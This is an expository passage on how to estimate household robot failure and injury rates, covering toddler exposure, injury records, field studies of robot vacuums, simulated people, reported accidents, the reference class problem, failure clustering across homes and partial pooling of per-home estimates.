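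The tester draws a scene in five successive layers: the household, such as two parents and a two-year-old; the hour of the day and what everyone is doing; each person's position relative to the robot; what they do there; and how they respond when the robot moves. If the tester over-samples only households with toddlers, the importance weights can't correct errors in the other four layers.

### Who is home, and when

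Censuses supply most of the household layer, including ages, household sizes and types of housing. They generally leave out pets, so the tester needs a separate survey for those.

In the 1970s, University of Michigan researchers took body measurements of more than 4,000 American infants, children and teenagers for use in product safety. A two-year-old is about 86 centimeters tall and a dining table about 75 centimeters high, so the child's head is level with the tabletop where the arm works. The measurements give children's sizes but not where children put their heads.

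Time-use diaries show when people cook, eat and clean, and for how long. However, people don't use a robot at the same times and places as they did the work themselves. In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave nine Swiss households Roombas for six months and collected cleaning diaries. The bathroom accounted for 35% of the use of ordinary vacuum cleaners but only 2% of the Roomba's, because people feared that wet spots would damage the robot. One man who vacuumed once a month ran the robot daily, while a family that vacuumed every day tried it a few times and gave up.

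Asking people in advance doesn't solve this problem. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) surveyed over 150 American parents about the routines a robot might join. Their answers can show what parents would accept, but most of these parents had no such robot to base a prediction on, and the survey covered parents of children aged 5 to 16, not toddlers.

### An exposure estimate

Suppose a robot works two hours a day and a toddler is within its reach for 5% of that time. The yearly exposure is then

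2 × 365 × 0.05 = 36.5 hours.

In the earlier risk assessment example, the arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the toddler fails to get out of the way nine times in ten. The table applies those figures to homes with a toddler.

| Share of working time with the toddler within reach | Exposure per home, hours a year | Injuries a year in 10,000 such homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 | 66 |
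| 5% | 36.5 | 330 |
| 20% | 146 | 1,300 |

Time-use diaries inform the two-hour figure because they show how much housework people could hand over to a robot. But the robot may take longer than a person to do the same work, or its owners may stop it early. In the Swiss homes, a third of the Roomba's runs lasted 15 minutes or less, as people tended to stop it by hand.

The diaries don't give the 5%, but some record who else was in the room, which sets an upper limit. Suppose a toddler is in the kitchen for 40% of the time that somebody is cleaning it. The floor within 1 meter of the robot covers about 3.1 square meters, or 26% of a 12-square-meter kitchen. A toddler who was equally likely to be anywhere on the floor would be within reach for about 10% of the working time. One who followed the robot around would be within reach for nearly 40%, and one who stayed on a play mat in the corner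 for none of it. The 40% could also change, because a parent who no longer has to clean may take the toddler out of the kitchen or leave the toddler there with the robot.

Wearable sensors can measure this share directly. Ozella, Gesualdo and colleagues (2018), in *Close encounters between infants and household members measured through wearable proximity sensors*, recorded face-to-face contact for two to five days in 16 homes with infants to study how infections spread. A parent's device can also detect a Bluetooth beacon sewn into a child's clothes. *Tracking Infant Development With a Smartphone* recommends this method because parents' estimates of time spent with an infant can be biased.

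*Now, I have my baby so I don't go anywhere* used beacons to measure how much of the time 21 young mothers were near their infants. Between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., the average was 81%, but nine mothers were near their infants for over 90% of the time and two for less than 60%. A tester could instead attach the receiver to a robot and use a shorter range.

A study like this wouldn't have to be large. If the share varied between homes with a standard deviation as large as its average, 16 homes would give a standard error of 25% of the average, and 100 homes would give 10%. Being near a robot is also common, and a sensor can record it without taking pictures, so the optimists have a good case that exposure can be sampled.

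The sensors should also count separate approaches, because two homes with the same hours of exposure can have very different numbers of them. If the toddler stays for 20 seconds at a time, 36.5 hours a year contain 6,570 approaches, compared with 438 if each visit lasts five minutes. A person detector that misses 1 approach in 1,000 would miss 6.6 a year in the first home and 0.4 in the second.

### What injury records can show

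Video of toddlers at home exists outside the collections that filter children out. For the Science of Everyday Play dataset, which *Growing Communicators* uses, an observer with a portable camera filmed toddlers and their caregivers going about their day. Families could stop the recording, for example while feeding or changing a child. The observers mostly didn't respond to the toddlers, but some toddlers still pointed at them or asked them to join in. Such footage could show how toddlers reach, climb and run, but it is less likely to show rare accidents, so safety researchers use hospital records.

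The main American source is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). According to CPSC's *Neiss Frequently Asked Questions*, NEISS collects records from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, chosen as a probability sample of more than 5,000. CPSC groups the hospitals by size and location, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and uses the sample to estimate national totals.

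Injury totals help a tester decide which scenes to include. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* reports about 3.1 million emergency visits in 2024 for injuries associated with stairs, ramps, landings and floors. Rates were highest among children under 5 and adults 65 or older. The test should therefore include a scene in which the robot leaves a laundry basket on the stairs, even if nobody knows how often that will happen.

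NEISS will have little data on injuries involving household robots for some time. If these robots sent 100 Americans to emergency departments in a year, a sample of one hospital in 50 would include about two of them. The system also counts injuries associated with a product whether or not the product caused them, and it misses anyone who didn't go to an emergency department.

Injury records also can't show how risky an activity is, because they leave out the time children spend on it without getting hurt. *Stages of development and injury* found that 64% of injured children aged 12 to 35 months at a children's hospital had been playing at the time. An hour of play would be 2.7 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else if toddlers played for 40% of the day, but less than half as dangerous if they played for 80% of it.

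The same problem affects the question of whether a parent in the room makes a robot safer. In *Domestic accidents due to children's falls*, somebody was looking after the child in 85% of falls at home. Supervision may still prevent many falls, since young children have somebody with them most of the time anyway. But the figure does show that a tester shouldn't assume a parent's presence rules out an accident.

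### Why recordings without a robot can't show reactions to one

The last layer is the chance of a reaction given the robot's motion. Footage of a home without a robot contains no reactions to one, so collecting more of it or reweighting it doesn't help estimate that chance.

Replaying recorded people in a simulator can produce too many collisions with adults and too few with toddlers, because the recorded people don't react to the robot. A recorded adult will walk straight into the robot's arm, which wasn't there during the recording. A recorded toddler will cross the far side of the kitchen and ignore the robot, although a real one might well grab it.

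The best evidence of how children behave around a machine at home comes from robot vacuums. In the study by Fink and colleagues, younger children let the Roomba bump into them, carried it around, put toys on top of it and built walls to trap it. Some raced it against a baby who had just learned to crawl, and even infants switched it on. *What happens if my child or pet sits on the robot vacuum*, from the manufacturer Vorwerk, says that children and pets should be kept away from the appliance. A tester who assumed that families follow this advice would leave out most of what these children did.

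*Baby-Robot Interaction* (Sandoval, Park and Neumann, 2025) examines 34 YouTube videos of babies with robot cleaners. Most of the babies were about 4 to 12 months old, and the risks included falling off the robot. People mostly post videos they find funny or cute, so the videos show that babies ride on robots but not how often.

Pets vary at least as much. In the Swiss homes, two cats and a dog were afraid of the Roomba, another dog tried to bite it, and one couple's cats played with it. In an earlier American study described by the NSF, one family's cat liked to sit near the robot, while another family thought their old dog was scared of it.

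Dogs may react differently to a larger machine. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (2026) tested whether a passing robot should curve away from a dog, using one pet dog chosen because it had reacted badly to delivery robots. The results can help a designer, but a tester can't use them to estimate how many dogs would attack a robot's arm.

The household studies are also too small to catch unusual behavior. Together, the Swiss study and a similar one in Atlanta included 38 children. If 1 child in 100 would hang from a robot's arm, there is a 68% chance that neither study included such a child.

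### After the novelty wears off

*Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009) describes the Atlanta study, which followed 30 households with new Roombas for six months. At two weeks, most households said they watched the robot for fun, but by the last visit hardly any did. One household had done 10 of the 11 activities on the researchers' list at two weeks but none of them, not even cleaning, at six months.

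Many studies of robots in homes are too short to show this change. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues placed a social robot with ten families for a week each. *Family Theories in Child-Robot Interactions* (2023) describes a longer trial, in which 16 homes had a reading robot for a month, but children's interest was still changing during that time. Some found new ways to use the robot, and others stopped using it.

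Suppose a toddler is within reach for 15% of the robot's working time in the first two weeks and 4% afterwards. The average over a year is 4.4%, or about 32 hours. A two-week study would predict 110 hours, more than three times as many. It could still underestimate the risk per hour, because parents probably watch a new robot more closely than one they have had for months. One of Sung's participants said that after two months she no longer kept track of how she used the Roomba, just as she didn't with her refrigerator.

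Long studies are hard to run by interview because people can't describe habits they no longer notice. Sung and colleagues ruled out video because homes are private, cleaning can happen at any hour, and the robot moves from room to room. They asked the first four households to keep a log with a disposable camera or scrapbook, but only one person did. A robot that automatically recorded distances and contacts would avoid most of these problems.

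### Simulated people

Simulated people can at least react to a robot that nobody has built yet. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which a robot shares a home with a virtual person. The simulator includes four male, four female and four neutral body shapes, and its virtual people have two basic skills: walking around, and picking things up and putting them down. To walk, a virtual person turns on the spot to face the next point on the route, then repeats one recorded walking cycle until reaching it. Simulating children and pets would require new bodies and new behavior.

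The researchers also had 30 people control the virtual person with a mouse and keyboard while working with two robot policies to move objects around a house. With simulated partners that the policies mostly hadn't trained with, one policy succeeded in 51% of runs and the other in 72%. With real people, both succeeded every time. People worked out what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans, or stepped aside to let it pass. Puig and colleagues conclude that their simulated partners don't accurately capture how people and robots interact.

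The optimists can point out that the policy that saved simulated partners more time also saved real people more time, although the difference between the policies in the real people's completion times wasn't statistically significant. The safety results are harder to use because the real people were steering a figure on a screen and couldn't get hurt. The robot collided with that figure in 12 to 13% of their runs.

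A toddler who chases the robot is more dangerous than one who ignores it, so simulating only people who ignore the robot can understate the risk, even though real adults get out of its way. A tester therefore needs simulated toddlers who approach, grab and follow the robot, and has to choose how often they do each.

### Planning for where a failure would land

A robot can use some of this information without knowing any frequencies, because it can often see where people are at that moment. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that some failures are inevitable and ask what each would hit. They divide the robot into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. The impact of a failure at time t is

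Σ P(harmful contact between part r and entity e | failure at time t) × S(e, r),

where the sum runs over all parts of the robot and all nearby people, pets and objects, and S is the severity of the contact. A motion planner adds this impact to the cost of moving and looks for the cheapest path. A robot carrying hot water down a hallway might then hold the bottle on the side away from a person, in case its grip fails.

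The team also built FailBench, a simulator that can make a joint go limp, a sensor drift or a gripper let go. Their experiment covers only dropped objects. An arm moved an object across a table along four paths, over things with a preset severity of 2 or 10. To predict the chance of contact, the software drew boxes around the carried object and each thing below it, then divided their overlap, as seen from above, by the area of the smaller box. The researchers then simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run.

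| Path | Cost of moving | Predicted impact | Average impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The prediction was close for two paths and too low by factors of about 10 and 13 for the other two. A planner minimizing predicted total cost would have chosen path 2, which had the worst impact in simulation. If each contact counted once, an average of 5.6 over 60 runs means at least 34 contacts from about 15 drops. The object probably bounced or rolled, which the overlap of two boxes doesn't predict.

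The formula includes people and pets, but the experiment had neither, and they would be harder to predict than objects on a table. In the roughly 0.4 seconds a bottle takes to fall 80 centimeters, a toddler running at 1.5 meters per second covers 60 centimeters. Someone would also have to decide how much worse it is to scald a child than to break a vase. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately leave out how often failures happen, so their impact score can make a robot safer but can't by itself give a tester a failure probability.

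### Recorded accidents

In January 2015, a robot vacuum in Changwon, South Korea, sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was napping on the floor, apparently treating it as dust, according to The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*. She couldn't free herself and called the fire department, but wasn't seriously hurt. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) notes that sitting and sleeping on the floor are common in South Korea. A base distribution measured in American homes would have given this scene a probability far too low for her home.

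Humanoid robots have injured children in public places. In March 2026, a dancing robot in a Chinese shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and kept dancing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). In August, a robot performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum's operator reached a settlement with her family, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Both OECD summaries are AI-generated.

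These robots were kicking and dancing close to a crowd, which a household robot has no reason to do. Nobody has published the number of such shows that ended without an injury, so the cases can't be used to estimate an injury rate even for shows. The cases do confirm that children come within reach of moving robots even when adults are nearby.

Another case shows why the tester should define failure by the harm done. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", so a log of malfunctions alone would omit the kick.

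### Experiments that nobody can run

Researchers can sometimes measure injuries without putting people or live animals at risk. In 2021, Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models of robotic lawn mower into dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog before detecting it, and none detected the youngest animals, which weighed less than 200 grams. Some models badly damaged the carcasses, while others consistently left them undamaged. A buyer or regulator can use that comparison without knowing how many hedgehogs visit a garden.

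A hedgehog carcass is a reasonable substitute for a live hedgehog, because hedgehogs often curl up and stay put when they sense danger. A crash-test dummy is a much poorer substitute for a toddler. It can show how hard a robot's arm hits a small head, but it doesn't run towards the arm, duck under it or pull on the gripper.

No ethics board would let researchers swing a fast arm near a toddler to find out what the child does. Boards do approve studies with gentler machines, such as the robot that Xu's team placed with families, which told jokes, danced and gave reminders. The parents in that study had agreed to take part. Researchers could go a little further by letting toddlers approach a slow, padded arm with a parent beside them, or by putting a fast arm behind a clear barrier and recording where the children try to reach. A tester could then replay those movements in a simulator without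 the barrier. But a toddler who has banged on the barrier a few times may stop reaching for the arm, and the recording would then make children seem more cautious than they would be around the robot at home.

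## Whether there is one failure rate or one for each home

Even if researchers could sample people, pets and objects correctly in every kind of home, the result would be an average, and people also disagree about whether an average over homes is worth having. A household wants to know how often the robot will fail in its own kitchen, which is its per-household failure rate. If qₕ is the rate in home h and wₕ is that home's share of all the tasks robots do, the average is

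p = Σ wₕ qₕ.

Very different sets of homes can have the same failure probability p. In the glass example, a glass stands near the edge in 1% of scenes, and the robot fails in 2% of those. Every home could have a glass there 1% of the time, or 1% of homes could always have one there because their tables are tiny, while the rest never do. In both cases, p is 2.01 in 10,000.

Suppose each robot does ten tasks a day. If all homes are alike, each has a failure about every 500 days. If the hazard is confined to 1% of homes, each of those homes has a failure every five days, and each of the others has one about every 270 years. The table shows what a company with 10,000 robots would expect to see in 30 days.

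| | Every home has the hazard 1% of the time | 1% of homes always have it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 603 | 603 |
| Homes with at least one failure | 585 | 103 |
| Homes with two or more failures | 17 | 98 |

A company can't distinguish the two cases by counting broken glasses alone, but it can within a month if it also records which home each report came from. A tester who visits each home only once can't distinguish them, because in both cases the tester would find a glass near the edge on 1% of visits.

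### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the household's difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups at once, and its probability depends on which group one uses.

Suppose the robot fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks in homes with toddlers, where parents move glasses away from the edge, and in 10 of 10,000 tasks in homes where people eat at a small table in the living room. One family has a toddler and eats at a small table in the living room, and the manufacturer has no records from other homes with both. The family could use either figure, or the average over all homes, which is 2 in 10,000.

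Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency, such as defining it as a physical tendency or a rational degree of belief, at least in the versions informative enough to guide decisions. People often think it affects only the frequency definition. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The family then has one probability of failure given that it has a toddler and another given that it eats in the living room, and both can be correct. But as Hájek acknowledges, this doesn't settle which one the family should act on.

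Doctors have the same trouble with individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects to a proposal that they treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief. He argues that the real problem is deciding what objective considerations the belief should depend on, which the proposal doesn't solve.

In looking for the narrowest group that has enough data, the family could keep narrowing from homes like its own to its own home, one table and one evening. Once the description is detailed enough to fix the outcome, the probability is 0 or 1, and nobody has data for it. A single home is a reasonable place to stop, because people buy a robot for a home, and the home's furniture and lighting and the family's habits mostly stay the same from day to day.

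A manufacturer can settle some disagreements between models that a single family can't. Suppose one model predicts 1 failure in 10,000 tasks for homes with a toddler where the family eats in the living room, and another predicts 10 in 10,000. Once the company has 2,000 such homes, each doing 300 tasks a month, the models predict 60 and 600 failures a month, so at least one of them will be clearly wrong. A single family would expect 0.03 or 0.3 failures in that month, so it would most likely see none whichever model was right.

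### How strongly failures cluster

If every home had nearly the same failure rate, the average would be accurate for each of them. Tests in real homes suggest that rates can differ a great deal. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) tested a robot on 109 tasks across ten homes in and around New York, with ten attempts at each task. The robot succeeded 81% of the time overall, but it opened the air fryer ten times out of ten in one home and never in another. It learned each task from about 24 new demonstrations in that home, so part of the difference may come from the demonstrations.

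The clustering was milder in *Robot Utility Models* (2024), where the policies had no such training in the new settings. They made ten attempts in each of 25 settings, such as opening a particular cabinet or picking up a particular bag, and failed 25 times in total. Twelve settings had no failures, while three accounted for ten of the 25 failures. If every setting had the same 10% failure rate, we would expect about nine to have no failures and about two to have three or more.

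The confidence interval for an average success rate can also exclude the rate in every environment tested. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) reports a policy that poured successfully in 13%, 27%, 67% and 67% of attempts in four environments. The average was 43%, with a 95% interval of 31 to 57%. This is the most uneven of 18 such results, so some of the spread is probably due to chance.

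Simulation allows many more repeats. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, sent a small wheeled robot around five simulated indoor maps and ran each of 5,480 scenario variants 20 times. In their safety campaign, a run failed if the robot came too close to an obstacle. Of the 10,065 failed runs, 94% came from variants that failed all 20 times. If every run had failed independently at the campaign's average rate of 39%, only about six variants in a billion would have failed all 20 times.

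In the other two campaigns, only about a third of failures came from variants that always failed. One of these campaigns added noise and dropouts to the robot's laser scanner, and the researchers attribute many of that campaign's failures to chance. The safety failures mostly occurred when there were many obstacles or when one appeared in the robot's path. In a comparable household case, a chair that always blocks the same doorway could stop the robot every day in that home and never in the one next door.

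Pasch and colleagues chose how many difficult variants to include, so the 94% is not a forecast for homes. Running each safety variant only once would have given almost the same failure rate and left 19 runs for new variants.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's success rate in one simulated house with its rate in others. The robot shares a home with networked devices such as smoke alarms and cameras, and an AI model decides how it responds to events. The researchers ran most tests in a house they had designed by hand, then tried one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten other homes based on real floor plans. They used 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted robot could complete, and Gemma succeeded in 42% of them. Its success rate in the main house was 60% after weighting the results to the same mix of tasks.

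Chance explains little of that gap. Gemma tried all 20 tasks twice in the main house, and 19 had the same result both times. In both runs, it correctly left the stove on while a resident was cooking. It wrongly switched the stove off in seven of the eight other homes where the researchers tested this. Some failures came from a lasting feature of the home. In two homes, for example, the office was dark, and the vision software failed to detect the mug the robot was supposed to put away.

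The success rates in the ten homes ranged from 4 of 17 tasks to 8 of 15, but that spread is no wider than chance would produce if all ten had the same underlying rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that results from one home can mislead a tester about others, but it provides no evidence that the underlying rate is much lower in some of the ten homes than in the rest.

Failures can also cluster by robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 9,834 attempts by a fleet of 96 robots. Two of the robots succeeded in most of their attempts, and two others failed in most of theirs. The cause could be the machine, its workspace or its task. If the machine is the cause, a household can ask for a replacement.

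Changing to another brand of robot may help less, because a home that is hard for one robot may be hard for its competitors too. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), the failures of policies with different designs were highly correlated, perhaps because the policies were all fine-tuned on the same data.

### More runs or more homes

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out how to divide a testing budget between repeats and new scenes. Their scenes are randomly configured IKEA shelves, on which two robots in two laboratories opened doors and drawers in 568 trials. With K scenes and J runs in each, the variance of the average success rate is

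(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between scenes and B is the average variance of a run within a scene. More repeats reduce only B/J. However many there are, the variance can't fall below σ²/K.

The choice of scenes had a large effect in their own data. One robot's success rate with drawers was 65%, 88% and 100% on three small random subsets of the shelves.

The same formula works for homes. The table shows how many homes a tester using plain random testing needs to estimate the glass robot's failure probability to within 10%.

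| Runs in each home | Homes needed if all are alike | Homes needed if 1% always have the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497,000 | 497,000 |
| 100 | 4,970 | 14,700 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,850 |

If all homes are alike, only the total number of runs matters, and 50 homes can be enough. If the hazard is confined to 1% of homes, the tester needs about 9,800 homes even with unlimited runs in each.

Finding a single affected home is easier. If 1% of homes are affected, the chance that n randomly chosen homes include at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. A test in 30 homes, the number Figure rented, would have a 26% chance of including an affected home, and a test in ten homes would have about a 10% chance.

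This assumes that the tester recognizes the hazard on arrival. A tester who has to wait for a failure needs 149 runs in an affected home to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With 149 runs in every home, the number of homes needed rises to 314, for a total of about 47,000 runs. Looking at the table is much quicker, but the tester has to know already that glasses near the edge are the problem.

Treating repeats as independent evidence can make a result look far more precise than it is. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives a success rate from 168,000 simulated runs of 40 tasks. The 95% interval is 76.5 to 76.9% if every run counts as independent. If only the tasks do, it is 74.2 to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a worse mistake in its own analysis, which had treated 3,200 overlapping recordings of robot movement as independent when they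 came from only four independent ones. The paper now gives the number of independent units beside every interval. For a household robot, that would usually be the number of homes.

When a robot works all day without anyone resetting the room, its jobs depend on each other in another way, because each one starts with whatever the last one left behind. In a home, a glass that the robot leaves near the edge of a table at breakfast could cause several failures by dinner. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, therefore recommends either treating a whole run of jobs as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

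These results all favor visiting more homes, and *Physical AI* gives similar advice for tests where the differences between sites dominate. But a tester with one run per home learns only the average failure rate. Measuring how much homes differ takes at least two runs, and preferably more, in each of many homes.

### Estimating the rate in a new home

Suppose a robot has done 50 tasks in a new home without a failure. The home's own record gives a failure rate of 0%, which is too optimistic, with a 95% upper limit of 5.8%. The average over other homes uses much more data, but none from this home. Partial pooling combines the two, giving the home's own record more weight as it grows.

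The tester first describes how failure rates vary across homes that already have the robot, often with a beta distribution. This has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n tasks, the estimate for the new home is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A clumsier robot than the one in the glass example might have failure rates that follow a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution across homes. The mean rate is 1%, but about half of homes are below 0.5%, and about one in 20 is above 4%.

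| Record in the new home | Rate from that record alone | Rate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks yet | None | 1% |
| 50 tasks, no failures | 0% | 0.5% |
| 50 tasks, 1 failure | 2% | 1.5% |
| 50 tasks, 5 failures | 10% | 5.5% |
| 500 tasks, no failures | 0% | 0.09% |

In the second row, the estimate is 0.5/(50 + 50) = 0.5%. The other homes count as much as 50 tasks in this home, because a + b = 50. They lower the 95% upper limit from 5.8% to 1.9%. If homes were much more alike, with a Beta(50, 4,950) distribution, the same 50 successes would lower the estimate only from 1% to 0.99%.

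Robot researchers already use related calculations. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, for example, reports beta-binomial intervals for the success rate on each task. Partial pooling across homes would require separate records for each home, which a fleet in service could supply. The new home would also have to resemble the recorded ones.

The beta distribution is a poor choice if homes fall into two distinct groups. In the version of the glass example where 1% of homes always have the hazard, nearly all failures happen in those homes. If the robot fails on its first task in a new home, the chance that the home is an affected one rises from 1% to

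(0.01 × 0.02) / 0.000201 ≈ 99.5%.

If failures are concentrated in a few homes, a household whose robot has broken a glass should expect the next failure in about five days. If all homes have the same failure rate, the broken glass was bad luck, and the expected wait is about 500 days. A household that knows only the average rate can't tell which estimate applies.

### Who needs which figure

Regulators have good reason to ask for an average, because they usually approve or recall a model for everyone and so need to know how much harm it will do in total. In the example with 10,000 robots, the expected total is about 20 failures a day whether the hazard is spread over all homes or confined to 100 of them. An average is also easier to check, because testers don't need enough runs in any one home to measure that home's rate.

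But the company shouldn't ignore a serious danger to a few households just because the average failure rate is low. If the failure were a scald instead of a broken glass, 100 homes with a failure every five days would justify urgent action even if the other 9,900 were almost perfectly safe. If the company knew where the failures clustered, it could also contact those 100 households immediately instead of recalling all 10,000 robots.

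Insurers are used to working with averages. ElMallah and colleagues cite a US figure of 1.5 water damage and freezing claims a year per 100 insured homes. An insurer can set an overall price from such a figure without knowing which pipes will burst.

An average failure rate is less useful to an insurer when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose each failure costs $20. At ten tasks a day, the average cost is about $15 per home per year. If 1% of homes always have the hazard, an affected home costs $1,460 a year and any other home costs about 7 cents. A policy priced at $15 would appeal mainly to households that had already lost several glasses, so the insurer would lose money unless it inspected homes or based its prices on past claims.

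Buyers need the failure rate for their own home, or at least for homes like it, because they bear the losses there, whatever the average across other households. Before the robot arrives, the best estimate may come from failure rates by scene type, combined with the household's own habits. After a few weeks, partial pooling can combine that estimate with the robot's record in that home.

Installers can act on a failure rate for each home before anything breaks. If the hazard is always present in 1% of homes, an installer who finds and replaces every unsuitable table prevents more than 99% of failures. If every home has a glass near the edge 1% of the time, the installer will still see one on 1% of visits, but moving it will prevent almost no failures over the following year. The company would do better to improve how the robot handles glasses.
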